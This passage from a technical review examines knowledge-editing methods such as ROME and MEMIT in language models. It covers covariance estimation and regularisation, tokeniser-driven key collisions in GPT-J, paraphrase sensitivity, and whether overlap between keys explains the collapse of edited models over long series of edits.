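| 10d | 100.0 | 95.7 | 76.6 |
| 44 million | 99.9 | 95.0 | 77.6 |

With d tokens, the results are no better than chance, even though ROME's constraint makes the edited key return its new value for any invertible C. This is probably because errors in C are so large near N = d that the edit also changes the values at other tokens of the prompt, and the model's output breaks down.

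Gupta and colleagues conclude that editing performance is nearly identical to the original with 2d tokens or more, and they recommend 10d to be safe. This conclusion holds better for the success rate of edits than for their side effects. With 2d tokens, the score for related facts is 6 points lower than with the full text. For single edits with MEMIT, it is 67.8 with 2d tokens, 74.9 with 10d, and 80.3 with the full text. The overlap coefficient describes damage to other facts, so measuring overlap requires more text than making a successful edit. With 2d tokens, the typical error in a coefficient is as large as the baseline.

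In Llama-2-7B, Gupta and colleagues found that the matrix was sometimes not invertible even with more than d tokens. They infer that many of the keys were highly correlated. Text is repetitive, so 20,000 tokens can easily produce fewer than 20,000 distinct directions.

### Noise in the inverse

Errors in C matter most in directions where ordinary keys barely vary. The eigenvalues of C are the average squared sizes of the keys along its principal axes, and inverting C replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal. If an eigenvalue is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0005 too low, the weight of that axis doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The same absolute error in an eigenvalue of 1 has almost no effect.

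Small samples produce such errors even when all directions are equally important. If the true eigenvalues are all 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory gives the range of the estimated eigenvalues. With 2d independent, normally distributed reference keys, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the inverse gives one direction about 12 times its proper weight. With 10d keys, they range from 0.47 to 1.73, and with 44 million keys in GPT-J, from 0.96 to 1.04.

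In real models, many of the true eigenvalues are also small. Liu, Si and colleagues say this is why C⁻¹ magnifies slight differences in wording, and more reference text wouldn't remove that effect. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tracks a running covariance matrix through a long series of edits. The ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue starts high, then falls and levels off as edits accumulate. The paper suggests that overweighting directions with small eigenvalues may contribute to weaker performance early on.

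The usual remedy is regularisation, which limits the influence of small eigenvalues. The simplest form adds a small constant ε to every eigenvalue, so no direction can have a weight above 1/ε. Gupta and colleagues added a small term like this to make the Llama-2 matrix invertible. Feucht suggests ignoring directions in which the keys hardly vary by treating their tiny eigenvalues as zero.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a more refined method by Ledoit and Wolf, which keeps the estimated axes and corrects each eigenvalue separately. But *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime* (2025) proves that the axes are also wrong when d is comparable to the number of samples, so vectors that should be orthogonal after whitening are not. The paper derives a correction for both errors for round, normally distributed clusters.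 A language model's keys don't have such a simple form, so using more text is safer.

Regularisation also changes what p means, because a value computed from C + εI, where I is the identity matrix, describes an editor that uses the same ε. MEMIT's own weighting of C does not help with small eigenvalues, because it multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves the small ones just as small relative to the rest. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* uses a factor of 15,000 for GPT-J.

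### Which facts get into the sample

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for an unusual pool of facts. Requiring all eleven models to know each fact favours easy ones, and Hu and colleagues don't report how many CounterFact records passed this filter.

The published lists suggest how this affects the tail, much of which comes from a few groups of similar names. Across the four models, 29 different facts appear among the highest overlaps. Seventeen of them state who made or developed a product, including seven about Microsoft products and four about Honda vehicles, and another six give a person's native language. The lists contain only facts with high overlaps, so they don't show the make-up of all 128.

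The mix of relations determines how many pairs could be similar in this way. CounterFact has about 34 relations. If all were equally common in the sample, about 240 of the 8,128 pairs would share a relation. If one relation supplied 40% of the facts, it alone would produce about 1,300 such pairs. A collision rate measured on one pool may therefore not apply to another, even for the same model.

Repeated subjects, such as the University of Washington, also raise the collision rate. CounterFact's 21,919 records cover 20,391 different subjects. If most repeated subjects occur twice, only about 1 in 20 random samples of 128 records would contain a repeat. The university may have appeared twice by chance, or keeping only facts that every model recalls may have left a small pool in which famous subjects recur.

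Using only facts that every model knows is sensible for comparing models, but to describe a single model, it is better to draw from all the facts it knows, including obscure ones. Comparing results from the two pools would show how much the selection of facts affects them.

### A sampling procedure

The following procedure addresses these problems for a single layer. The numbers are for a collision rate like GPT-J's and should change if a pilot sample has a very different rate.

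1. Define the pool before looking at any keys. Keep one fact per subject, and record each fact's relation and the number of facts that pass each filter. Limit the share of any one relation, or report results for each relation separately.
2. Draw at least 480 facts at random, and preferably about 1,400, since collisions probably come in clusters. This is cheap, because even 1,400 short prompts contain far fewer tokens than the reference text. Divide the facts into several separate sets of equal size to see how much the results vary.
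3. Collect at least 100d reference tokens from many different articles, leaving out articles about the sampled subjects. For GPT-J that is about 1.6 million tokens. In theory, the typical error in a small coefficient is then a tenth of the baseline, though dependence between tokens makes it somewhat larger. At the speed that Gupta and colleagues report for 44 million tokens, this takes about 13 minutes per layer.
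4. Split the articles into two halves and estimate C from each. Compute P with both versions, and multiply the corresponding entries. The average product estimates the average squared overlap without the noise from C, because the errors in the two halves are independent. If it is clearly lower than the average square from either half alone, collect more text.
5. Inspect the smallest eigenvalues of C. If the matrix needs regularisation, report the constant, and repeat the measurement with a constant ten times smaller and one ten times larger. A finding about small overlaps should survive both changes.
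6. Recompute every summary for growing numbers of facts, with several random draws at each size. Plot the median absolute overlap, the RMS overlap and the collision rate against m, with error bars. To calculate error bars from a single sample, resample whole facts and exclude every entry that pairs a fact with its own copy.
7. List the colliding pairs, and repeat the analysis without the largest groups of similar names. Publish the facts, the number of reference tokens and the matrix P, so that others can test a different selection.

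## What the measured vectors stand for: words, subjects or facts

An overlap matrix has one row for each fact, but the key in that row comes from the last token of the subject's name. In many prompts the relation comes after that token, and in the lowest layers the vector there may contain little of the name. Two facts can therefore have a coefficient close to 1 because they share a subject, because their subjects' names end in the same token, or because training has given two distinct subjects almost the same key. Only the last of these is evidence of how a model fits its knowledge into limited space.

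### Two facts about one subject

The sentences "University of Washington is based in Seattle" and "University of Washington is located in Seattle" are identical up to "Washington", and the words after it cannot influence the key, so a model computes the same key for both in every layer. The coefficient of 1.00 would also appear in a network with random weights, or for two unrelated facts about the university, such as its age and its colours, if both sentences began with the name. All 316 of Hu and colleagues' matrices must contain these two entries.

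Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured how much the relation changes a key when the relation comes before the subject's name. They attached 100 Wikidata relations, such as father and doctoral advisor, to one subject, John Smith, and for comparison attached each relation to a different person. They wrote every fact with two templates and computed the average Euclidean distance between the keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

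| Template | Same subject | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| "John Smith's father is ..." | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| "The name of the father of John Smith is ..." | 10.5 | 26.2 |

When the subject comes first, the distance between the keys of two facts about it is exactly zero. When the relation comes first, attention can carry information about it to the end of the name, and the distance rises to 40% of that between different subjects. If all keys had the same length and those of different subjects were at right angles, this would correspond to a cosine of about 0.84 between two facts about John Smith. The key therefore depends partly on the relation but mostly on the name. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* that the cosine between the keys of two facts about one subject approaches 1 in GPT-J. Both groups measured raw keys, and whitening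 could increase or decrease the relation's effect.

A key is therefore more like an address for a subject than for a fact. One value can encode the university's city, age and colours in different directions, and attention in later layers can pick out the one relevant to the prompt. A coefficient of 1 between two facts about the same subject causes a problem for the model only when an editor tries to give their shared key two different values.

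Pairs of facts about the same subject are rare in CounterFact. Duan and colleagues' S2RKE dataset has 4.9 facts per subject on average, and a random sample of 128 of its facts would typically contain one or two such pairs. The choice of dataset alone can therefore add collisions to an overlap matrix.

### Why seven pairs collide in GPT-J

The 14 entries of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J have a likely explanation in the model's design. In GPT-2, attention comes first in each block, and the MLP layer works on the result, as the formula in *VISIT* (2023) shows. GPT-J runs the two parts side by side on the same input. If x is the vector that enters the block and a is the output of attention, the keys are

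GPT-2: k = σ(W_in norm(x + a))

GPT-J: k = σ(W_in norm(x))

where norm stands for the normalisation step. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) confirms that the MLP output in GPT-J depends on the previous layer's state and not on the attention output of the same layer. The side-by-side layout saves communication between processors. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that it raised training throughput by 15% in the software library used for GPT-J, with comparable results early in training.

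In the first block, x is the embedding of the current token, a vector that the model looks up in a table. GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that GPT-J instead applies position information only inside attention, so that information never enters the residual stream. The first MLP layer of GPT-J therefore computes the same key for a token wherever it occurs. So at layer 0, the matrix P compares the last tokens of 128 names, and any two names that end in the same token have a coefficient of exactly 1 in both directions.

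According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), GPT-J uses the GPT-2 tokeniser. This tokeniser separates letters, digits and punctuation before it forms tokens, so "10.1" and "8.1" both end in a separate "1". Hu and colleagues do not list the tokens in their subjects' names, so the splits in the table below are inferences from these rules. The last column gives the share of an edit to the first subject that reaches the second.

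| Subjects | Likely last tokens | Coefficient in GPT-J, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mac OS X 10.1 / Windows 8.1 | "1" in both | 1.00 |
| Croatia / Independent State of Croatia | "Croatia" in both | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov / Nikolay Nekrasov | "ov" in both | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000 / Honda S2000 | "2000" with and without a leading space | 0.13 |
| Suzuki GSX-R750 / Honda CB550 | "750" and "550" | 0.10 |
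| Nokia N70 / Nokia N80 | "70" and "80" | at most about 0.07 |

All seven colliding pairs have names that can end in the same token, and no other pair among the 29 facts in the published lists appears to. The highest value below 1.00 is for an operating system and a sports car whose names both end in "2000". The tokeniser uses different tokens for "2000" after a space and after a letter, so the two keys are only somewhat similar. Anyone can check the remaining splits, such as those of Rambaud and Trabaud, with the public tokeniser.

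Hu and colleagues interpret these pairs as closely related knowledge, partly because the pairs recur in models with different architectures and training data. But the GPT-2 models and GPT-J share a tokeniser, so the shared endings recur too. For personal names, it is hard to tell whether related knowledge or shared endings explain the overlap, because an ending such as "-ov" is a sign that a person may speak Russian. The two explanations lead to different predictions for products, where the vectors for the two operating systems overlap but those for the more closely related Nokia phones do not.

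If the token explanation is right, we can't learn anything about training from these collisions. An untrained copy of GPT-J would produce the same 14 entries, because identical inputs give identical keys whatever the weights are. An edit at this layer also couldn't be specific to a subject. An edit to Mac OS X 10.1 would change the layer's output at every separate "1", including those in prices and section numbers. Editors normally work on later layers of GPT-J. Dong and colleagues, for example, changed layers 3 to 8.

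The design may also explain why the same seven pairs have high coefficients in GPT-2 but, except for the University of Washington pair, stay below 1. In GPT-2, attention adds information from earlier tokens before the first MLP layer computes its key, and the position vectors also differ. "Windows" and "Mac OS" can therefore affect the key of the final "1".

### Consequences for comparing models

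The drop from 1.00 to 0.13 in GPT-J may come from its architecture, so it doesn't necessarily show that larger models make finer distinctions. GPT-J is the largest of the four models compared, but it is also the only one that runs attention and the MLP layer in parallel. At layer 0, this makes two keys either exactly equal or as different as the keys of two separate tokens, which would produce such a gap at any model size.

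*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports that the Pythia models also use the parallel layout. They should therefore have exact token collisions at layer 0, although the pairs may differ from GPT-J's because the tokeniser is different. The pairs should be the same in all three Pythia models, since these share a tokeniser and Hu and colleagues gave them the same facts. Any rise in kurtosis with model size at that layer would then have to come from the thousands of small overlaps, which shrink as hidden width grows in any case. This prediction is untested because Hu and colleagues did not publish the Pythia matrices.

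Tokenisers could also affect the comparison between model families. Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits. Eight of the 28 different subjects in the published lists have names ending in the digit 0, among them Windows 2000, the Nokia N70 and the Honda CB550. In Llama-2 all eight end in the same token, which adds 28 pairs of subjects with matching last tokens. In the earlier mixture modelled on GPT-J, adding 28 pairs with a coefficient of 1 would lower the kurtosis from about 930 to about 220. The real effect would be smaller, because Llama-2 runs attention first and its coefficients should be below 1. Some of Llama-2's lower kurtosis may therefore come from how its tokeniser splits numbers, although Hu and colleagues attribute it to the architecture.

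### Do fading token collisions explain the trend with depth?

Earlier layers have higher kurtosis than later ones. If shared last tokens produce large overlaps in early layers, those overlaps should shrink as attention brings in the rest of each name. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studies this process in a Pythia model that recalls which sport an athlete plays. For two-token names, attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the surname's position, and MLP layers 2 to 6 then retrieve the sport. Keys from about layer 2 onward can therefore distinguish two athletes with the same surname.

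A duplicate in Hu and colleagues' data complicates the seemingly natural explanation that kurtosis falls because collisions fade. The duplicate, the University of Washington, keeps its coefficient of 1.00 at every depth, while the other six pairs can fade. The values in the table are illustrative calculations, not measurements. They use the mixture from the earlier section, with the standard deviation of the remaining overlaps fixed at 0.01.

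| Coefficient of the six other pairs | Kurtosis with the duplicate | Kurtosis without the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 930 | 1,050 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 570 |
| 0.2 | 1,950 | 72 |
| 0 | 2,470 | 3 |

If the sample had no duplicate, fading token collisions alone would lower the kurtosis from about 1,000 to 3. With the duplicate, the same fading raises the kurtosis, because two entries of 1 then stand out more from the rest. The kurtosis can then fall only if the small overlaps grow. Once the six pairs have faded completely, a standard deviation above about 0.016 for the small overlaps brings the kurtosis below its starting value of 930, and 0.03 brings it to about 120.

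Token collisions alone therefore probably do not explain the published trend. Typical overlaps between subjects may really increase with depth, as Hu and colleagues believe, perhaps because later keys reflect what kind of thing a subject is. Their sample contains many software products and many people, so the keys within each group could become more alike. The published data are not enough to check this, because Hu and colleagues list individual coefficients only for layer 0. Following the seven pairs through all the layers and recomputing the kurtosis without the duplicate would show how much of the trend remains.

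### One subject in different words

A key that represents a subject should stay stable when the wording changes. Yan and colleagues tested this in layer 5 of Llama-2, using 100 CounterFact facts and three kinds of change. They had GPT-4o mini write ten other names for each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". They put the tokens of each name in ten random orders. They also combined the prompts with 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. The table shows the overlap coefficients, which are 1.0 for an unchanged key.

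| Change | Coefficient with the original key |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Unrelated long text | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Another name for the subject | mostly below 0.4 |
| Tokens of the name in random order | mostly below 0.4 |

Some renamed and shuffled subjects had keys that were no closer to the original subject's key than random keys were. An edit to "Slovenia" would therefore mostly fail to apply when the country is called by another name. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model's own vectors make poor keys for editing, and they train a small additional module to bring the keys for one subject closer together.

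The results do not separate the effect of a subject's identity from that of its last token. Shuffling "Sloven" and "ia" puts "Sloven" last, so it changes both the order and the token at which researchers take the key. Only some alternative names for a subject keep its last token, as "Republic of Slovenia" does. In a two-dimensional plot of keys for Slovenia, Yan and colleagues found some alternative names close to the original and others far away. Sorting the names by last token would show whether the last token accounts for the difference.

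The results for long text are easier to interpret because the name stays the same. Unrelated context alone can reduce a subject's coefficient with itself to as low as 0.2. Hu and colleagues took each key from a single sentence, so an overlap of 0.3 between two different subjects may be as large as the overlap of one subject with itself in another context.

Unrelated text can also produce a key similar to a subject's. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys most similar to those of CounterFact subjects, leaving out passages with the subject's own token. Many of the best matches had a whiten similarity above 2,500. Besides the match between Michael Jordan and a passage ending in "Kobe", they report scores of 8,469.9 for the football player Emmitt Smith and a passage about baseball pitchers, and 3,570.2 for the BMW Z3 and a passage ending in "The Toyota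 Celica".

Dividing these scores by 11,008, the self-similarity assumed earlier for Michael Jordan, puts them on the same scale as the coefficients in the table. A score of 2,500 becomes 0.23, and the Emmitt Smith score becomes 0.77. An unrelated passage could then overlap with a subject more than another name for that subject does. Some high scores were inevitable because the search picked the best matches from a very large collection. But if similarities followed a normal distribution, the largest of 80 million would be about 590, so chance does not explain scores in the thousands. The examples suggest that keys in layer 5 reflect the topic or type of a thing, such as athlete or car, and not only its last token.

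The same text can usually be split into tokens in many valid ways, although a model's tokeniser always produces the same split. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.6% of alternative tokenisations brought back the answer the model gave before an edit or a related method for removing knowledge was applied. This fits the view that an edit attaches to a particular sequence of tokens more than to a subject, but the figure is an average over six methods and does not measure keys directly.

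### How whitening magnifies a change of wording

Liu, Si and colleagues found much more stable keys than Yan and colleagues did. They compared statements, questions and instructions about the same fact, using 200 samples from S2RKE, and found raw cosines of about 0.9 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosines were above 0.84, and the average between different subjects was 0.11.

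The two studies changed different things. Liu, Si and colleagues varied the sentence around a name, which resembles Yan and colleagues' test with long text more than their test with other names. They also measured raw cosines, whereas Yan and colleagues whitened the keys. Whitening can change the cosine a lot. For example, let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, and let one fact have the key (1, 0.1) in a statement and (1, −0.1) in a question. The raw cosine is 0.98. Whitening multiplies the second entry by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The coefficient p is then zero, so an edit made with the statement would have no effect on the question.

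Liu, Si and colleagues call this effect the covariance trap. They measure it by the activation deviation D, the distance between what an edit adds to the value in the original wording and what it adds in another wording. For a single exact edit to fact i, the update formula gives a simple expression for D. If i′ is the same fact in other words,

D = |1 − p(i,i′)| ‖δᵢ‖

so the trap amounts to a coefficient p that falls well below 1 although the raw cosine is high. Yan and colleagues' values of 0.2 to 0.9 for an unchanged name in new surroundings are consistent with this.

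Liu, Si and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker than their measurements. To simplify the update, they assume that the difference between the two keys is orthogonal to the edited key after whitening. By the formula above, this would make p(i,i′) equal to 1 and D equal to zero, so the assumption removes the deviation that the argument is supposed to explain. The trap exists only if the change of wording alters the whitened key partly along that key's own direction, as it does in the example.

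In their measurements, replacing C with the identity matrix moderately lowered D, by a third in the Qwen model (from 26.1 to 17.4) and by about 15% in the Llama model (from 2.6 to 2.2). Whether a deviation does harm depends on the tolerance radius R, the largest random disturbance of a value that still leaves the new answer in place. For edits of single facts in the Qwen model, R was about 92.9, far above either deviation. When one value was used for several facts about a subject, R fell to 23.3, so the average deviation exceeded it with C but not with the identity matrix. In the Llama model, R for such joint edits was 1.7, so both deviations exceeded it.

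*SUIT* (2025) addresses a similar problem with an editing method that computes the keys of 10,000 entities and finds the directions in which they hardly differ. It removes those directions from the key of the subject to be edited, on the assumption that they carry no information about the entity. Whitening tends to do the opposite and gives rarely used directions the most weight. Such a direction may contain only traces of wording, but it may also distinguish two similar subjects, so neither treatment is right in every case.

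### Raw keys in early and late layers

These low cosines between different subjects conflict with Hu and colleagues' plots of raw keys. The choice of model is very unlikely to explain the conflict, because Hu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, and the average cosine of 0.11 (an angle of about 84 degrees) comes from its developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model.

The layers differ much more. Liu, Si and colleagues took their main measurements at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B, and found average cosines near zero in layers 7 to 11 and in layers 15 and 17 of the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Hu and colleagues plotted the last layer, where the network predicts the next token. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study of arithmetic, leaves out the final layers because activations there mostly reflect the upcoming answer. The same words, such as "is" or "was", can follow many subjects' names, so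 predicting them could give otherwise different keys a large shared component. This would explain why raw keys are far from orthogonal in the last layer but nearly orthogonal on average in earlier ones.

Liu, Si and colleagues also found exceptions, such as a cosine of about 0.5 between the keys of the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16. These names end in different digits, so a shared last token does not explain the overlap. When they edited the model to state that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it gave a similar answer for the iPhone 11, with or without the covariance matrix. For most subjects in their benchmark, dropping the matrix did little harm. The score for unrelated facts was 63.3 without it and 63.8 with it. Their evidence supports near-orthogonality for typical pairs of subjects in these layers, but not for similar subjects, which are the most likely to interfere with each other.

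### Controls for words, subjects and relations

Researchers can find out what a key represents by changing one property of a prompt at a time. The table shows what to expect in three idealised cases, in which a key depends only on the last token, only on the subject, or on the whole fact.

| Comparison | Example | Last token only | Subject only | Whole fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different subjects, same last token | Mac OS X 10.1 / Windows 8.1 | high | low | low |
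| Same subject and relation, different last token | "The capital of Burma" / "The capital of Myanmar" | low | high | high |
| Same subject, different relation before the name | "The capital of Croatia" / "The currency of Croatia" | high | high | low |

The comparison with matched last tokens needs several partners for each subject that share its last token but are otherwise unrelated to it, such as "section 3.1" and "a rise of 2.1" for Windows 8.1. At layer 0 of GPT-J and the Pythia models, the coefficients between a subject and its partners should be exactly 1, so the comparison also tests the code. Their decline in later layers shows how quickly the rest of the name comes to dominate the vector. Researchers should also report how many pairs in the main sample share a last token, and recompute every summary without those pairs. This requires only the tokeniser and the overlap matrix they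 already have.

Paraphrases need two versions, one that changes the sentence around the same name to measure the effect of context, and one that uses another name for the subject to test whether the key depends on the subject itself or on the word for it. The results set an upper limit for the main measurement. For example, if the same name in two contexts has a median coefficient of 0.6 in some layer, an overlap of 0.5 between two different subjects is nearly as large as overlaps get in that layer.

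A control with the same subject and different relations must put the relation before the name, because otherwise the coefficient is 1 by construction. A second control uses different subjects after the same words, as in "The native language of" followed by two names. High coefficients in this second control would mean that the shared opening words contribute to the overlap. This is a real possibility in CounterFact, where many prompts about people begin this way.

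Each comparison should use both raw and whitened keys, in every layer of the same model. A suspected collision can then be compared with a matched pair. If two subjects overlap no more than unrelated names with the same last token do in that layer, their overlap is not evidence that the model stores them together.

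## Whether overlap predicts that editing one fact will disturb another

Editing one fact affects every fact with an overlapping key, whether the overlap comes from shared words, a shared subject or something else. Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" why long series of edits fail. The algebra is sound for a single layer, but it is less clear whether overlap explains when edited models break down or predicts which facts they will lose.

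### From overlap to forgetting

The argument has four premises:

1. Different facts have nonzero overlap coefficients.
2. Every edit changes a value, so the differences δ are not zero either.
3. The disturbances accumulate over a series of edits. Hu and colleagues write that they "accumulate linearly" and eventually tend towards infinity.
4. A large enough disturbance makes the model forget a fact.

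The explanation assumes that keys have nonzero overlap and that edits are nonzero. The overlap matrices support the first assumption, and the second is true by definition. But both would also hold for keys in random directions, so the explanation depends mainly on how disturbances accumulate and when they cause forgetting.

Hu and colleagues repeatedly applied ROME to GPT-J and tracked the model's confidence in a set of unrelated facts. Confidence fell as the edits accumulated, until the model had forgotten the facts. They show the result in a single chart and do not compare each fact's loss with its overlap coefficients, so we can't tell whether the facts with the largest p were lost first. The run shows that repeated ROME edits damage unrelated facts, but explanations other than overlap also predict this.

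One of these is a flaw in ROME itself. Cao and colleagues cite two studies that trace its collapse partly to using two inconsistent kinds of key. The exact update divides by kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, which is always positive. If a program puts two different keys into this product, the result can be close to zero, which makes the edit enormous. Hu and colleagues do not say whether their version of ROME had this problem.

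### How fast interference grows

After n edits, the squared length of the change in fact j's value is a double sum over all pairs of edits i and k:

Σᵢ Σₖ p(i,j) p(k,j) (δᵢ · δₖ)

The terms with i = k are never negative, so they add up. The other terms can have either sign. If the overlaps have mean zero and the edits are independent, these other terms cancel on average, and the typical change is √n times the typical overlap times the length of one edit's δ. The change grows in proportion to n only if the separate disturbances point in the same direction.

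Each entry in the table gives the change in an unedited fact's value as a multiple of one edit's length. The entries are illustrative calculations using the baseline overlap 1/√d (0.018 in GPT-2 Small and 0.008 in GPT-J), not results from Hu and colleagues.

| Edits | GPT-2 Small, independent | GPT-2 Small, fully aligned | GPT-J, independent | GPT-J, fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
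| 1,000 | 0.57 | 18 | 0.25 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 180 | 0.78 | 78 |

If edits are independent, it takes about d of them to move a value by the length of one edit, where d is 3,072 in GPT-2 Small and 16,384 in GPT-J. Yet Hu and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT make models unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. Small random overlaps could explain this only if each edit is much longer than the original values, as Yan and colleagues' measurements in Llama-2 suggest, or if the edits are not independent.

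There are good reasons to doubt independence. A distribution centred on zero over the whole matrix does not imply that each fact's overlaps average zero. For example, a series of edits to people's native languages could have slightly positive overlaps with another person's key and push its value towards names of languages. Suppose the mean overlap is only 0.002 and the average cosine between the changes in value is 0.1. With a typical overlap of 0.018, the aligned part of the interference exceeds the random part after about 800 edits. By 10,000 edits, the value has moved by 6.6 edit lengths, compared with 1.8 if the edits were independent.

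If an editor fixes the new values in advance, each edit also has to undo the interference that earlier edits have caused at its key. This lengthens δ, so the edit disturbs other values more. For otherwise independent edits at the baseline overlap, the squared disturbance is then (1 + 1/d)ⁿ − 1 instead of n/d, in units of one edit's original squared length. In GPT-2 Small, 10,000 edits would move a value by 5.0 times the original edit length.

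*More Edits, More Stable* reports signs of both problems during 20,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. AlphaEdit's weight changes to Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew steadily. In ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, the cosine between consecutive weight changes was far from zero.

### Evidence from pairs of facts

Duan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that edits are lost more often when their keys are similar. They used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J, either about one subject or about two different subjects, and compared the cosine between the raw keys with the success of the first edit. When the edits shared a subject, and so had almost identical keys, the first edit succeeded much less often. This held whether they made the edits one after the other or together. They plot the success rates but don't give exact values.

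They also compared six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, repeating each test 30 times with different facts. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when all edits concerned one subject. The other three methods, which do not rely on such keys, were hardly affected, but they were weaker editors to begin with. In another test of the key-based methods, the first edit in a series scored much lower when the last edit shared its subject than when it did not. This suggests that the later edit caused the loss.

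The overlap coefficient explains these results well, since the change made by the second edit applies almost fully to the first fact. If MEMIT makes both edits together and their keys are identical, its least-squares solution is roughly the average of the two requested changes, so each fact gets about half of the change requested for it. In a pilot with CounterFact, Duan and colleagues kept the total number of edits fixed and raised the number per subject from one to three. The edits succeeded less often, but the scores for neighbouring facts did not change, which suggests that the extra damage stayed among facts with nearly the same key.

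But this compares keys that are almost identical with keys that are not. It does not show whether an overlap of 0.3 does more damage than one of 0.1, and most pairs of different subjects have overlaps smaller than that. The lost facts were also recent edits, which may be more fragile than facts learned in training.

A later study, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of similarities. It tested five editors on GPT-J with RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts related to each edit. Some of these facts should change with the edit. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France should also change the country of the Colosseum (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023). In Huang and colleagues' tests, on average, 62.5% of the facts that should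 change did so correctly, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

An edit did more damage to the facts meant to be preserved when their keys had a higher cosine with the edited fact's key. Damage was also greater where the preserved facts lay close together, which was the clearest pattern in the data. For facts that were meant to change, results were better when the keys were moderately similar, but very similar keys could make the results worse if the intended answers differed.

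Huang and colleagues describe these patterns as correlational. They grouped whole edits by the similarity of their neighbours instead of following individual pairs, and they used raw cosines. Some of the preserved facts also concern the edited subject itself, such as an athlete's nationality after a change of team, so the damage rate is weak evidence of how edits affect unrelated subjects. This may be why AlphaEdit had the highest rate, 71.2%, because restricting edits to little-used directions cannot protect a fact that has the same key as the edited fact.

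### Other explanations for collapse

The double sum contains the changes in value as well as the overlaps between keys. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *DeltaEdit*, studies both. It defines superimposed noise as the squared length of the total change at an edited fact's key, minus the squared length of the change from that fact's own edit. In GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B, editing success declined as this noise rose, and dropped sharply above a threshold. The threshold fits the view that interference doesn't change a model's answer until a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. However, anything else that builds up over a series of edits would also increase along with the noise, so the correlation doesn't show that the noise caused the decline.

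AlphaEdit had smaller average key overlaps, but its performance still declined over long series of edits. Cao and colleagues conclude that reducing key overlap is not enough. Their own editor makes the new change in value nearly orthogonal to earlier ones when the accumulated disturbance at a new key passes a moving threshold. They report a 16.8% improvement in editing performance over the strongest alternative. These findings extend the overlap account more than they contradict it. Orthogonal changes remove the cross terms from the double sum but leave the squared terms, so interference should still grow with √n.

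Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, propose a different cause. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of outer products, each linking an input direction to an output direction with a strength called a singular value. They found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the directions with the largest singular values. Keeping only the outer products with the largest singular values, up to 5% of the sum of all singular values, recovered about 62.6% of Llama-3-8B's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Random changes in these directions did much more harm than random changes of equal size in directions with small singular values.

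They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Performance fell quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20, when the dominant directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. But by their measure, the dominant part of the matrix as a whole was well preserved until about round 15, when the measure began to drop sharply. That drop came too late to have started the decline in performance, although smaller rotations may have contributed.

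A filter that removes the dominant input and output directions from every update gives stronger evidence. With this filter, MEMIT kept an efficacy of 83.45% after 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, whereas unfiltered MEMIT degraded rapidly. But removing input directions from C⁻¹kᵢ also changes the overlaps, because it alters the share of the edit that reaches every other key. The result therefore doesn't show whether the filter works by removing the dominant directions or by changing the overlaps.

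Shared meaning is another candidate. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, gave MEMIT batches of 100 edits to Llama-3-8B. Its success rate was 86% for random facts from ZsRE, but lower when every fact had the form "The capital of [country] is [city]":

| Batch | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Random facts | 86% |
| Capitals, in French | 71% |
| Capitals, in Chinese | 64% |
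| Capitals, half in French and half in Chinese | 56% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to directions that the facts share because of common concepts and sentence patterns, but they did not measure the keys. With the relation before the subject, the shared words could make the keys overlap, and the changes in value could also align because every answer is a city. The capitals came from a different source than the random facts, so they may simply have been harder to edit. Yu and colleagues' method removes shared directions from the edits. In tests with 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it had a higher success rate than MEMIT but was worse at preserving unrelated facts, scoring 83.1 against MEMIT's 88.3 on CounterFact.

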